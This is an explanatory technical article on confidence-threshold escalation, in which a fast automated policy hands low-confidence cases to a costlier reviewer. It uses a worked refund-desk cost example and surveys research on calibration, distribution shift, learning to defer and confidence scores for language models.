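# Confidence-threshold escalation: when a fast policy should call a costlier reviewer, and how the trigger fails under distribution shift

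## Fast policy, reviewer and threshold

Confidence-threshold escalation divides decisions between a fast policy and a costlier reviewer. The fast policy, an automated system, handles every case first. If its confidence score falls below a preset threshold, the case goes to the reviewer, which may be a larger model, a slower reasoning process or a person. Organisations use this arrangement when most cases are easy enough that reviewing every one would be wasteful, but mistakes are too serious to leave the fast policy on its own.

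The arrangement depends on the fast policy having low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. It often does, as long as new cases resemble those engineers used to tune the system. When the cases change, the fast policy can be confident but wrong, and those mistakes go through without review.

### The escalation loop

At an online shop's refund desk, for example, a request arrives with the customer's message and the order record. The fast policy, an AI agent built on a small language model, proposes a decision, such as a full refund. The system then computes a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the decision is more likely to be right. For a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, the usual score is the probability it assigns to the label it picked.

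Next the system compares the score with a threshold, say 0.85. A request to return unopened headphones after a week scores 0.97, so the shop pays at once. When a customer reports that the parcel arrived empty, the fast policy proposes a refusal with a score of 0.62. That is below the threshold, so the system escalates the case and the reviewer decides.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, write the loop as an algorithm for any number of classifiers. The system runs the first classifier and stops if its highest class probability exceeds that classifier's threshold. Otherwise it runs the next, and if it reaches the last one, it accepts that classifier's answer. Researchers call such a chain a cascade and often use "deferral" to mean escalation. Cascades are appealing partly because engineers can join existing models without retraining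 them, and can change how often later models run by moving the threshold.

The escalation rate is the share of cases that go to the reviewer. A missed escalation is a wrong decision that scored above the threshold and so took effect without review. Raising the threshold reduces missed escalations but increases the escalation rate. How many missed escalations it prevents for a given increase in the escalation rate depends on the score.

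Escalation differs from abstaining, in which nobody answers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, defines a model with a reject option as one that returns either a prediction or a special rejection symbol. At the refund desk, a rejection symbol alone would leave the customer waiting. Escalation sends the case to a reviewer who answers, but the reviewer can be wrong too. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that the classical theory of rejection is the special case of a two-model cascade in which the second model never errs.

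A router examines the request and picks a model before any model has answered, whereas a cascade decides whether to escalate after the first answer exists (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*). A shop that sends every claim above $500 straight to a person is routing. This avoids a first attempt that would have been thrown away, but it also loses any information that attempt would have provided. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes each design as incomplete, because a single-step router cannot revise its choice once the answer is available, and a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but cannot freely choose the next model. Many production systems combine the two.

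Some requests can't be settled by any reviewer because only the customer has the missing fact. For example, two orders may match the description, or the message may not mention whether the seal was broken. In these cases, it makes sense to ask the customer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, treat deferring, re-planning, asking and stopping as separate responses to doubt, and argue that a single score is too coarse to represent an agent's unreliability. The right response depends partly on whether the doubt comes from gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or would remain with the same inputs even if the model had unlimited training data (aleatoric uncertainty).

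### The refund desk in numbers

PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported in early December that Amazon Web Services had added refund agents to its customer-service product. The figures for the shop in this example are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The agent decides 1,000 refund requests a day. A wrong decision costs the shop $40 on average, whether the shop pays a refund it did not owe or refuses a fair claim and loses the customer. A human review costs $4 in staff time. The reviewers get 5% of their cases wrong and can together handle 200 cases a day.

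Sending every request to review would cost $4,000 in staff time. The reviewers would still make 50 mistakes, costing another $2,000, so the daily bill would be $6,000. The shop can review only 200 of its 1,000 requests, however, so it can escalate at most 20%. Without review, it pays $40 for each of the agent's mistakes. With a threshold, the shop reviews only the requests that score below it. The costs of a mistake, a review and the reviewer's own errors determine the score below which a review is worth paying for, but on a busy day the limit of 200 may force the shop to set the threshold lower.

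The example assumes that reviewers err on 5% of escalated cases, which is probably optimistic. Escalated cases are harder than average, and a person who errs on 5% of ordinary requests may err more often on empty parcels and disputed signatures.

### Calibration and ranking quality

Engineers choose a threshold by running the fast policy on a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known right answers. They can use the same set to check two properties of the confidence score.

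An agent's confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Of 100 refund decisions scored 0.9, about 90 should be right. If only 75 are, the agent is overconfident, and a threshold of 0.85 lets all 100 through without review, even though the shop would have wanted them checked. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that choose which model or component to run, and found that miscalibration was the leading failure, at 75%, in systems that choose among whole models.

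Ranking quality is how well the score places right decisions above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A score can have either property without the other. If the agent is right on 90% of requests and gives every request a score of 0.9, the score is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, so the threshold can only accept everything or escalate everything. If a score ranks requests very well and every value is then halved, the order stays the same, but a decision that should score 0.96 now scores 0.48. With the threshold still at 0.85, all 1,000 requests go to the reviewers.

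Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on how the shop uses the score. It needs calibration to review exactly those requests whose chance of error exceeds some figure, but ranking is enough to fill its 200 review slots with the day's most doubtful requests. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, take the ranking approach with an agent that operates a computer. They decide what share of tasks a stronger model should take over, then use the scores from earlier tasks to find the matching threshold.

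### Three kinds of distribution shift

Calibration and ranking quality both describe a score on a particular population of cases, and may not hold on a different one. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and the cases on which engineers trained it or chose its threshold. At the refund desk, it can take three forms.

New kinds of input may arrive. For example, the shop starts selling downloadable games, and customers write in about licence keys that don't work, when every earlier request concerned a parcel. Models often do badly on examples far from their training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes of such examples: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, the world changes, and some people construct inputs to mislead a model. A fraudster might do this by trying different wordings on the refund agent.

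The proportions of known types of request may change while each type stays the same. Suppose that, among requests scored 0.9, the agent is right on 95% of ordinary returns and 70% of gifts returned without a receipt. In autumn, ordinary returns make up four fifths of these requests, so the agent is right on 90% of them overall and the score is well calibrated. In January, gifts make up half, so accuracy falls to 82.5% and the same score overstates it. Jitkrittum and colleagues deliberately produced this sort of shift by training image classifiers on a collection with 500 pictures of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then testing cascades of those classifiers on a set with every class equally represented.

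The right answer for a given input may also change. The shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14. An agent that learned the old rule from past cases still approves a request made on day 20, with a score of 0.97, although it should now refuse. In the usual notation, P(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer given input x, has changed, while the inputs have not. No score computed from only the request and the agent can reflect this change, because neither has changed.

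Real changes tend to combine the three. Downloadable games are a new kind of input, they probably have their own return terms, and if they sell well, parcels will make up a smaller share of the inputs.

### From the reject option to agents

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition and a general relation between error and rejection rates. In later computer vision work, the second opinion came from another program. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector with 38 stages of rising complexity, each of which either discarded a patch of the image or passed it on. Their example of a first stage used two simple brightness comparisons, with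 a threshold low enough to keep every face in a validation set while discarding 60% of the patches without one. On a test with 75 million patches and 507 faces, the full detector needed an average of only ten such comparisons per patch. Its early stages could only rule a face out, whereas a refund agent can approve or refuse on its own authority. The pattern returned in the 2020s with language models. FrugalGPT, one of the systems that Moslem and Kelleher survey, calls models in a fixed order, has a small separate model score each answer, and stops at the first answer that clears its threshold. Agents can also hand over a half-finished task. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a small model worked on computer tasks and gave up control to Claude Opus 5, a much larger model, when its uncertainty passed a threshold. The best pairing completed 73.66% of tasks, against 72.90% for Opus working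 alone, and cost 19.2% less.

Commercial products now offer versions of this arrangement. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a tool that lets a cheaper Claude model carry out a task and consult a stronger one on decisions it cannot reasonably solve. *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, part of the company's documentation, lists typical times to consult: before committing to an approach, when the same error keeps recurring, and before declaring the work finished. This only loosely resembles the refund desk's loop, because the working model itself asks for help and keeps the task after receiving advice. The economics are the same, though, and Anthropic's *Advisor tool* page describes the product as a weaker fit for workloads in which every turn needs the stronger model's full capability.

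Microsoft's Azure Content Understanding, which extracts values such as invoice totals from documents, is closer to the textbook form. Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, explains that language models tend to be overconfident about their own answers, so a separate model trained for the purpose gives extracted values a confidence score between 0 and 1. A large insurer used these scores, and links from each value to its place in the document, to decide what its staff should check, and cut human review work by nearly half compared with its earlier systems. Filcik attributes the result to calibrating the scores on real, representative documents rather than to any single "magic" threshold.

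## When review is worth its cost

The refund desk's threshold of 0.85 follows from three figures: a wrong decision costs $40, a review costs $4, and reviewers get 5% of cases wrong. The shop finds the threshold by comparing the expected loss from acting on the agent's decision with the expected loss from sending the case to a person.

### The break-even score

Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is right. If the shop acts on the decision, its expected loss is (1 − p) × $40. Suppose for now that reviewers never err, so a review costs only $4. Review then pays when (1 − p) × $40 exceeds $4, or when p is below 1 − 4/40 = 0.90. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is therefore 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives a lower expected cost than any other, provided the score is perfectly calibrated.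 A score that is consistently too high or too low raises the expected cost.

If reviewers err at rate e, the shop still pays for some mistakes after paying for review. At an error rate of 5%, escalating a case costs an average of $4 plus 5% of $40, or $6. The shop should now escalate when p is below 1 − e − 4/40, which is 0.85. The empty-parcel claim, at 0.62, would cost $15.20 on average if the agent decided it alone, so review saves $9.20. A request at 0.87 would cost an average of $5.20 if the agent decided it alone and $6 with review. The reviewer would be right 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the agent, but that improvement is worth only $3.20 and the review costs $4.

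These thresholds apply only if every mistake costs the same. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for costs that vary by case, which the shop could apply using each item's price. If a wrong decision costs about as much as the item, the threshold is 0.94 for a $400 camera and 0.55 for a $10 phone cover. For a $4 keyring, a review costs as much as the mistake it might prevent, so it isn't worthwhile however low the score. Hendrickx and colleagues similarly require that rejecting cost more than a right answer and less than a wrong one for a reject option to be useful.

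The same calculation can account for the limit of 200 reviews a day. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, capping the escalation rate has the same effect as raising the price per review. Suppose that on a busy day the 200 most doubtful requests are those scoring below 0.70. Without the cap, the shop would choose a threshold of 0.70 if a review cost $10, since 1 − 0.05 − 10/40 = 0.70. The $6 above the actual price is what one more review would save that day after paying for the reviewer's time, so the manager can compare it with the price of overtime.

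An agent that decides when to ask for help may weigh these costs differently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, together with a note on how accurate a simple rule was for cases of that kind. Each model made its prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these choices to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate was above 100%, so that model tended to escalate whatever accuracy the note gave.

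Telling the models about the costs helped some of them. When a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate if its chance of being right is below 75%. Stating the cost ratio barely changed how often Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly, from 62.0% to 63.9%, but it chose correctly 78.8% of the time when it also reasoned at length first. Fine-tuning it on worked expected-cost calculations brought it close to 100%, as long as the note supplied the accuracy. Without the note, the model made up an accuracy figure and fell to about 84%. A shop that compares the score with 0.85 in ordinary code doesn't rely on the agent to weigh costs, but it still needs a good score.

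### Chow's rule and the general rule

For a perfect reviewer, the threshold is the one in Chow's 1970 rule. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the rule rejects a case when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − c. At the refund desk, c is 4/40, or 0.1, so the threshold is again 0.90. Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8.

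Chow's rule leaves out how good the reviewer is. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the rule that includes it. Let q be the chance that the reviewer is right on a particular case, and count costs in units of one error. Keeping the case costs 1 − p on average, and escalating it costs (1 − q) + c. Escalation is therefore cheaper exactly when

q − p > c.

Escalation is worthwhile when the reviewer's chance of being right, q, exceeds the fast policy's by more than the cost of review. Setting q to 1 for every case gives Chow's rule, and setting it to 0.95 gives the refund desk's threshold of 0.85. With more than two models, the best choice for each case is the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost.

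A wrong choice costs the shop an amount equal to how far the case is from break-even. Reviewing the request at 0.87 wastes 80 cents, while failing to review the empty parcel wastes $9.20, so small errors in placing the threshold matter much less than errors in ranking the cases. Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to multi-step agents, where the quantity to estimate is whether stepping in would change the outcome. This can differ a lot from the chance that the task will fail.

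### When confidence alone is enough

The general rule depends on q, and a system can't observe how the reviewer will do on a case without calling the reviewer and paying for the call. Most cascades look only at the fast policy's confidence. The argument that this is good enough has three premises:

1. Whatever a review costs, and however many reviews there are to spend, the best cases to escalate are those with the largest advantage, q − p.
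2. The confidence score puts cases in order of p.
3. Going from the lowest p upwards gives the same order as going from the largest advantage downwards.

The best escalation rule sends the reviewer the cases where its advantage over the fast policy is largest. A threshold on the fast policy's confidence picks the same cases at every escalation rate if two conditions hold. The confidence score must rank cases in the same order as p, the fast policy's true probability of being correct, and the cases with the lowest p must also be the ones where the reviewer's advantage is largest. The argument depends mainly on the second condition. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that when it holds, a threshold on the true p is as accurate as the optimal rule for any share of cases escalated.

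A reviewer with a constant error rate always meets this condition. If q is 0.95 on every request, the advantage is 0.95 − p, so ranking requests from lowest to highest p also ranks them from largest to smallest advantage. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this case on handwritten digits, pairing a very small network with a highly accurate reviewer, and found confidence competitive with rules trained to decide when to escalate.

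The condition also allows reviewers to do worse on hard cases, as long as their accuracy falls more slowly than the agent's. The table replaces the shop's uniform 5% reviewer error rate with invented figures for four kinds of request.

| Request | Agent right (p) | Reviewer right (q) | Advantage (q − p) | Net saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened headphones | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −$3.60 |
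| Worn shoes returned as new | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | $2.00 |
| Empty parcel | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.28 | $7.20 |
| Disputed signature | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −$2.00 |

In the first three rows, review has a larger advantage when confidence is lower, even though reviewers are right on only 90% of empty parcels. The disputed signature is an exception. It has the lowest confidence, so any threshold that sends the empty parcel to review also sends the signature, and each signature review loses the shop $2. Better calibration would not help, because 0.55 is already the correct confidence for the agent, and the trigger lacks information about the reviewer.

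### Specialists and unanswerable cases

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three settings in which the orders can differ: a specialist reviewer, cases that nobody can get right, and the shift towards rare classes described earlier. In the specialist test, the fast policy was MobileNet V2, trained on all 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photo collection. The reviewer was a larger network, EfficientNet B0, trained on every picture in the 119 dog categories but only a fraction of the pictures in the other categories. The researchers compared the usual confidence threshold with a rule that also used the reviewer's confidence. That rule runs the reviewer on every picture, so it saves no computation in practice, but it indicates how much a better trigger could gain.

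Extra information improved little on the plain threshold when the reviewer was trained on all the non-dog pictures as well as the dogs. The gain was large when the reviewer was trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures, because the plain threshold kept sending it doubtful ones, on which it did worse than the fast policy. Even the reviewer's own confidence was an unreliable guide, because it could be very high on pictures outside its training.

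Human reviewers have specialities too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes them to a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should keep those cases despite its doubt and pass on more cases of the illnesses the doctor knows well, including some it is fairly confident about.

Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, so that neither the fast policy nor the reviewer could learn anything useful about those classes. The fast policy's confidence on those classes was correctly low, so a large share of the pictures the threshold escalated were ones the reviewer classified no better. The researchers found the same weakness on a collection with naturally occurring errors in 60% of its labels.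 A refund desk has this problem when the courier has lost the delivery record. If agent and reviewer each have an even chance of being right, leaving the agent's decision alone costs $20 on average, and review raises that to $24.

### Reviewers that are larger but no better

The researchers in those experiments made the reviewer weak on purpose, but a reviewer can also be weak without anyone planning it. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of clinical trials and say whether a treatment had raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The candidate reviewer was Gemma 4 31B, a model nearly eight times as large that had no training on the task. The small model answered 92.7% of 1,218 test questions correctly, while the large one answered 87.5% correctly and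 used about eight times as much compute.

Escalating the least confident tenth of the small model's answers to the large model raised accuracy to 93.3%, a gain of eight answers, though Li did not calculate a margin of error for the gain. Escalating the next tenth as well lost 20 right answers and made the two models together less accurate than the small model alone. Escalating the least confident 30% gave 89.7% accuracy, below the 91.1% expected from escalating a random 30%. The small model was usually right when it was moderately unsure, and the large model often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Li had seen similar results with an earlier version of the small model and released the new one with escalation switched off.

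*System Switch* (2026) tested fast game-playing models that could hand a decision to a slower reasoning model. The best trained player was right on 86% of 600 decisions, and the reasoning model on 69%. No escalation rate made the pair more accurate than the player alone, although choosing which decisions to escalate by confidence beat choosing them at random. In both studies, the fast policy had been trained on the task and the reviewer had not. This is common when a company adapts a small model to its own work and uses a general-purpose model as the reviewer.

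A weaker reviewer can still be worth calling if it is right on cases the fast policy gets wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) chained three models that check text for false statements, with the strongest first. For three of the error types it tested, accuracy peaked when the first model escalated 20% to 30% of items. For another, any escalation lowered accuracy. Before setting a threshold, an engineer therefore has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that threshold would escalate, not just its average accuracy.

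### Predicting the reviewer's advantage

If engineers have past cases that both the fast policy and the reviewer have answered, they can train a small model to predict the reviewer's advantage and use the prediction to decide when to escalate. Jitkrittum and colleagues compare three versions. Diff-01 learns from a label that is 1 when only the reviewer was right, −1 when only the fast policy was right and 0 otherwise. Diff-Prob uses the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to the right answer. MaxProb predicts the reviewer's top probability and subtracts the fast policy's top probability. Once trained, none of them has to call the reviewer to decide whether to escalate.

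Each learned rule is a tiny network that reads only the fast policy's output: its ten highest probabilities, how spread out the probabilities are, and which class it picked. The chosen class lets the network learn which classes the reviewer handles well. With the dog specialist, the learned rules could escalate pictures that the fast policy classified as dogs and keep the rest, and they did best when few escalations were available. With random labels, they learned not to escalate pictures that the reviewer was also unlikely to get right. Diff-01 also helped when rare classes became more common. At the refund desk, a learned rule could leave disputed signatures with the agent. To train it, the shop would need reviewers to decide a sample of past requests of every kind, including some on which the agent was confident.

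Learned rules can also fail. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and Diff-01 overfit even though its network had only two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. If the fast policy's output doesn't predict the reviewer's mistakes, the network can do no better than output the same q every time, which makes it equivalent to a confidence threshold. The network also adds nothing when the reviewer's probabilities are exactly right, because the fast policy already estimates them. Useful examples can be scarce too. In Li's data, the large model was right where the small one was wrong on only 37 of the 1,218 test questions, and Li detected no difference between a learned rule and plain confidence.

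*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found a similar problem with medical images. At lower escalation rates, two learned rules escalated misclassified images, but one deteriorated once it was escalating about 15% of cases and the other at about 40%. One of them also appeared to have learned an unwanted shortcut for deciding what to escalate.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more dependable way to train the rule. It weights the training cases once by how well the fast policy handles them and once by how well the reviewer does, then trains a scorer to tell the two weightings apart. A new case goes to the reviewer if it looks more like the cases the reviewer handles well than those the fast policy handles well. The shop could change its escalation rate by moving the scorer's threshold,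 without retraining.

All the methods compared performed about equally on clean data, but they differed when reviewers had seen only a fifth of the examples outside their speciality. Plain confidence did extremely badly on a skin-image dataset, and Diff-01 failed on a tissue-image dataset. The new method ranked first or second across the difficult settings, though one version also lost accuracy on the tissue images. The confidence threshold is therefore hard to beat for an ordinary pair of models, and a learned rule is worth using mainly when there is evidence that variation in the reviewer's accuracy can be predicted from the fast policy's output.

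### Learning to defer

The rules above leave the fast policy unchanged. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains the policy and the escalation rule together to minimise the whole system's mistakes. They proved that this method reduces to ordinary training with a reject option when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case. This condition is the training counterpart of the constant-error condition for a confidence threshold.

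In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) build the proposal into standard classifier training by adding an "escalate" output beside the possible answers. Training raises the probability of the right answer on every case, and also raises the probability of escalating on cases the reviewer got right. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule for a reviewer who costs nothing, which is to escalate when the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

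Training the fast policy and its escalation trigger together matters most when the policy is too small to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, with the reviewer handling the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained alone tries to fit both groups and may fit neither, whereas one trained to work with the reviewer can concentrate on the smaller group and hand over the rest. In simulations of this kind, their method beat separately trained confidence estimates for the model and the reviewer by 6.4 percentage points on average. It also needed less data, reaching 70.1% accuracy against 62.3% with 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew half the classes.

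Mozannar and Sontag's test with real human labels put no cost on review. The simulated reviewer answered as an average human annotator would and was right on 95.2% of pictures. The jointly trained system was right on 96.3%, against 95.1% for the confidence method. But it escalated 48% of the pictures, while the confidence method escalated only 21%. A refund desk that can review only 20% of its requests could not use the jointly trained system as it stands. Mozannar and Sontag note that a cost per review is easy to add to the theory. Any comparison of escalation rules needs either such a cost or equal escalation rates.

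Dividing work between two decision-makers can change how errors are distributed across groups, as well as overall accuracy. In another of their experiments, a classifier was used to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. It wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a higher rate than other tweets, a gap of 0.226. The simulated reviewer's gap was 0.03. Dividing the tweets between them by confidence produced a gap of 0.449, about twice the classifier's own, and joint training did not reduce it significantly.

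Research in 2025 and 2026 has largely moved beyond a single fixed reviewer. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) consider several reviewers, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers reviewers who change. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) lets a language model repeatedly reconsider whether to escalate while it is writing its answer.

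*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) examines how many language models a cascade should contain. At the best settings, each escalation point yields the same expected gain in accuracy per dollar spent on later models; otherwise, moving money between points would improve accuracy. Across five benchmarks, the best two-model cascades from a pool of eight models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than choosing a single model. Bouchard then replaced the real confidence scores with simulated ones that ranked answers well and reflected only whether the current model was right. With those scores, allowing more than two models improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Real scores also tend to be low on questions that later models get wrong. Another reviewer adds less when the score is worse at distinguishing the current model's own mistakes from those that all the models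 make.

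## What a confidence score tells you

The cost calculation compares p, the agent's chance of being right, with a threshold of 0.85. Nobody can observe p for a single refund request, so engineers use a score in its place. They can compute this score from the model's own probabilities, ask the model how sure it is, run it several times, or train a second model to predict its mistakes. These methods can give very different scores for the same decision.

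### Scores for a fixed list of answers

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and three common scores summarise those probabilities. The highest class probability is the probability of the answer the classifier picked. The margin is the gap between the highest probability and the second highest. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, so low entropy means high confidence.

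Suppose the refund agent chooses between a full refund, a partial refund and a refusal. It gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 for a scratched lamp, and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for a late parcel. The highest probability is 0.60 in both cases. The lamp has the smaller margin between its top two answers, 0.22 against 0.40, but the parcel has the higher entropy, 1.37 bits against 1.09. A shop with one review slot left would review the lamp if it used the margin and the parcel if it used entropy. With only two possible answers, all three scores rank cases in the same order.

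The highest class probability suits the cost calculation best because it is already an estimate of p. We would have to convert a margin of 0.22 into a chance of being right before comparing it with 0.85.

### Scores for a generated answer

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This corresponds to the highest class probability, but it falls with every token added. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a reply of 5 tokens scores 0.90 and a reply of 50 tokens scores 0.36. A threshold of 0.85 would accept the short reply and escalate the long one, even though every token had the same probability.

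The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both replies a score of 0.98. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on tasks that included translation. Using the whole-sequence probability escalated too many long outputs, while using the average overcorrected and escalated too many short ones.

Averaging can also hide the one token that matters. Suppose a 50-token reply contains 49 routine tokens at 0.99 and a refund amount at 0.30. The average is still 0.97. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried quantiles. They sorted the token probabilities and used the one at a chosen position, such as the lowest, which here is 0.30. A well-chosen quantile beat both the whole-sequence probability and the average, but the best position varied from task to task. A small model trained on several quantiles gave the most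 consistent results.

Bouchard found similar variation with newer models. On trivia questions, two-model cascades gained 6.5 percentage points over a single model when they used the lowest token probability and 6.0 when they used the average. On programming problems, they gained 5.8 points with the lowest and 6.6 with the average.

The choice of tokens also affects how well the score works. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a model fill in a form with a short answer and a longer explanation. Averaging over the short answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for averaging over everything the model wrote, including the form's punctuation. The refund desk should likewise score the words that state the decision and leave out the apology to the customer.

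### Stated confidence and repeated samples

Some commercial providers don't release token probabilities, but any language model can state its confidence in words or as a number. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of probabilities. Stating confidence takes little extra compute because the model can do it in the same response as the answer.

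Stated confidence can be unreliable because models tend to repeat a few high values. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The format of the question also matters. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number, which is the most convenient format for setting a threshold.

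*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using the probabilities of the digits to spread the values out. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a simple version for the first decimal place, where 9 stands for 0.95, 8 for 0.85 and so on. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.88. Another model that also writes "0.9" but is surer of the 9 gets a higher score.

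Training can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model with 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one, where s is its stated confidence. For questions the model gets right 60% of the time, the average reward is 1.2s − s², which is highest when s is 0.6, the model's actual accuracy on those questions. Training cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size.

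Repeated sampling estimates confidence from how consistently the model answers. Engineers run the same request several times with some randomness and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the score. If eight of ten runs refuse a refund, the score is 0.8. This works without access to the model's internals, but ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one and can produce at most ten different scores. Bouchard and Alves and Vermeersch both left it out of their comparisons because of the extra compute.

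Researchers disagree about which of these methods is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better for less common questions, and a third in which agreement among samples beat stated confidence. It also shows that the ranking can change with how researchers measure the methods, even when the answers are identical.

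### Classifiers on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations. A small classifier can learn to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch took the 2,304 activations from the last layer of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, after it had written its answer. Their classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. They trained it on about 75,000 answers they graded automatically, then compared it with other scores on 10,705 new answers, of which 81% were right.

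| Score | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| Average token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Same model judging its answer in a second call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% |

The last column gives the share of answers a system can accept without review by using a threshold, if 95% of the accepted answers must be right. The classifier has by far the largest share, although its calibration is the worst in the table. Stated confidence ties for the best calibration but is useless for deciding which answers to accept, because its values cluster around the model's overall accuracy whether the answer is right or wrong.

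More than 98% of the questions in the comparison ask for a fact from a supplied passage. The comparison also covers only one small model, so larger models may do better at stating their confidence. A company that rents a closed model can't read its activations, so Alves and Vermeersch also trained predictors on only the text of the question, passage and answer. These predictors matched token probability with an AUROC of 0.80, but with the best one, a system could accept only 22.7% of answers at 95% accuracy.

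### Calibration and order under a threshold

Suppose the refund agent's scores are perfectly calibrated, and a software change then squares each one. A score of 0.97 becomes 0.94 and a score of 0.62 becomes 0.38. The order of the requests stays the same, so if the shop escalates the lowest 15%, it reviews the same 150 requests as before.

A fixed threshold of 0.85, by contrast, now escalates every request that originally scored below about 0.92, since 0.92 squared is about 0.85. If 150 requests a day originally scored below 0.85 and another 130 scored between 0.85 and 0.92, the shop now escalates 280, which is more than its 200 review slots. A request with a true chance of being correct of 0.885 costs $4.60 on average if the agent decides it and $6 with review, so reviewing the extra 130 would also waste about $182 a day.

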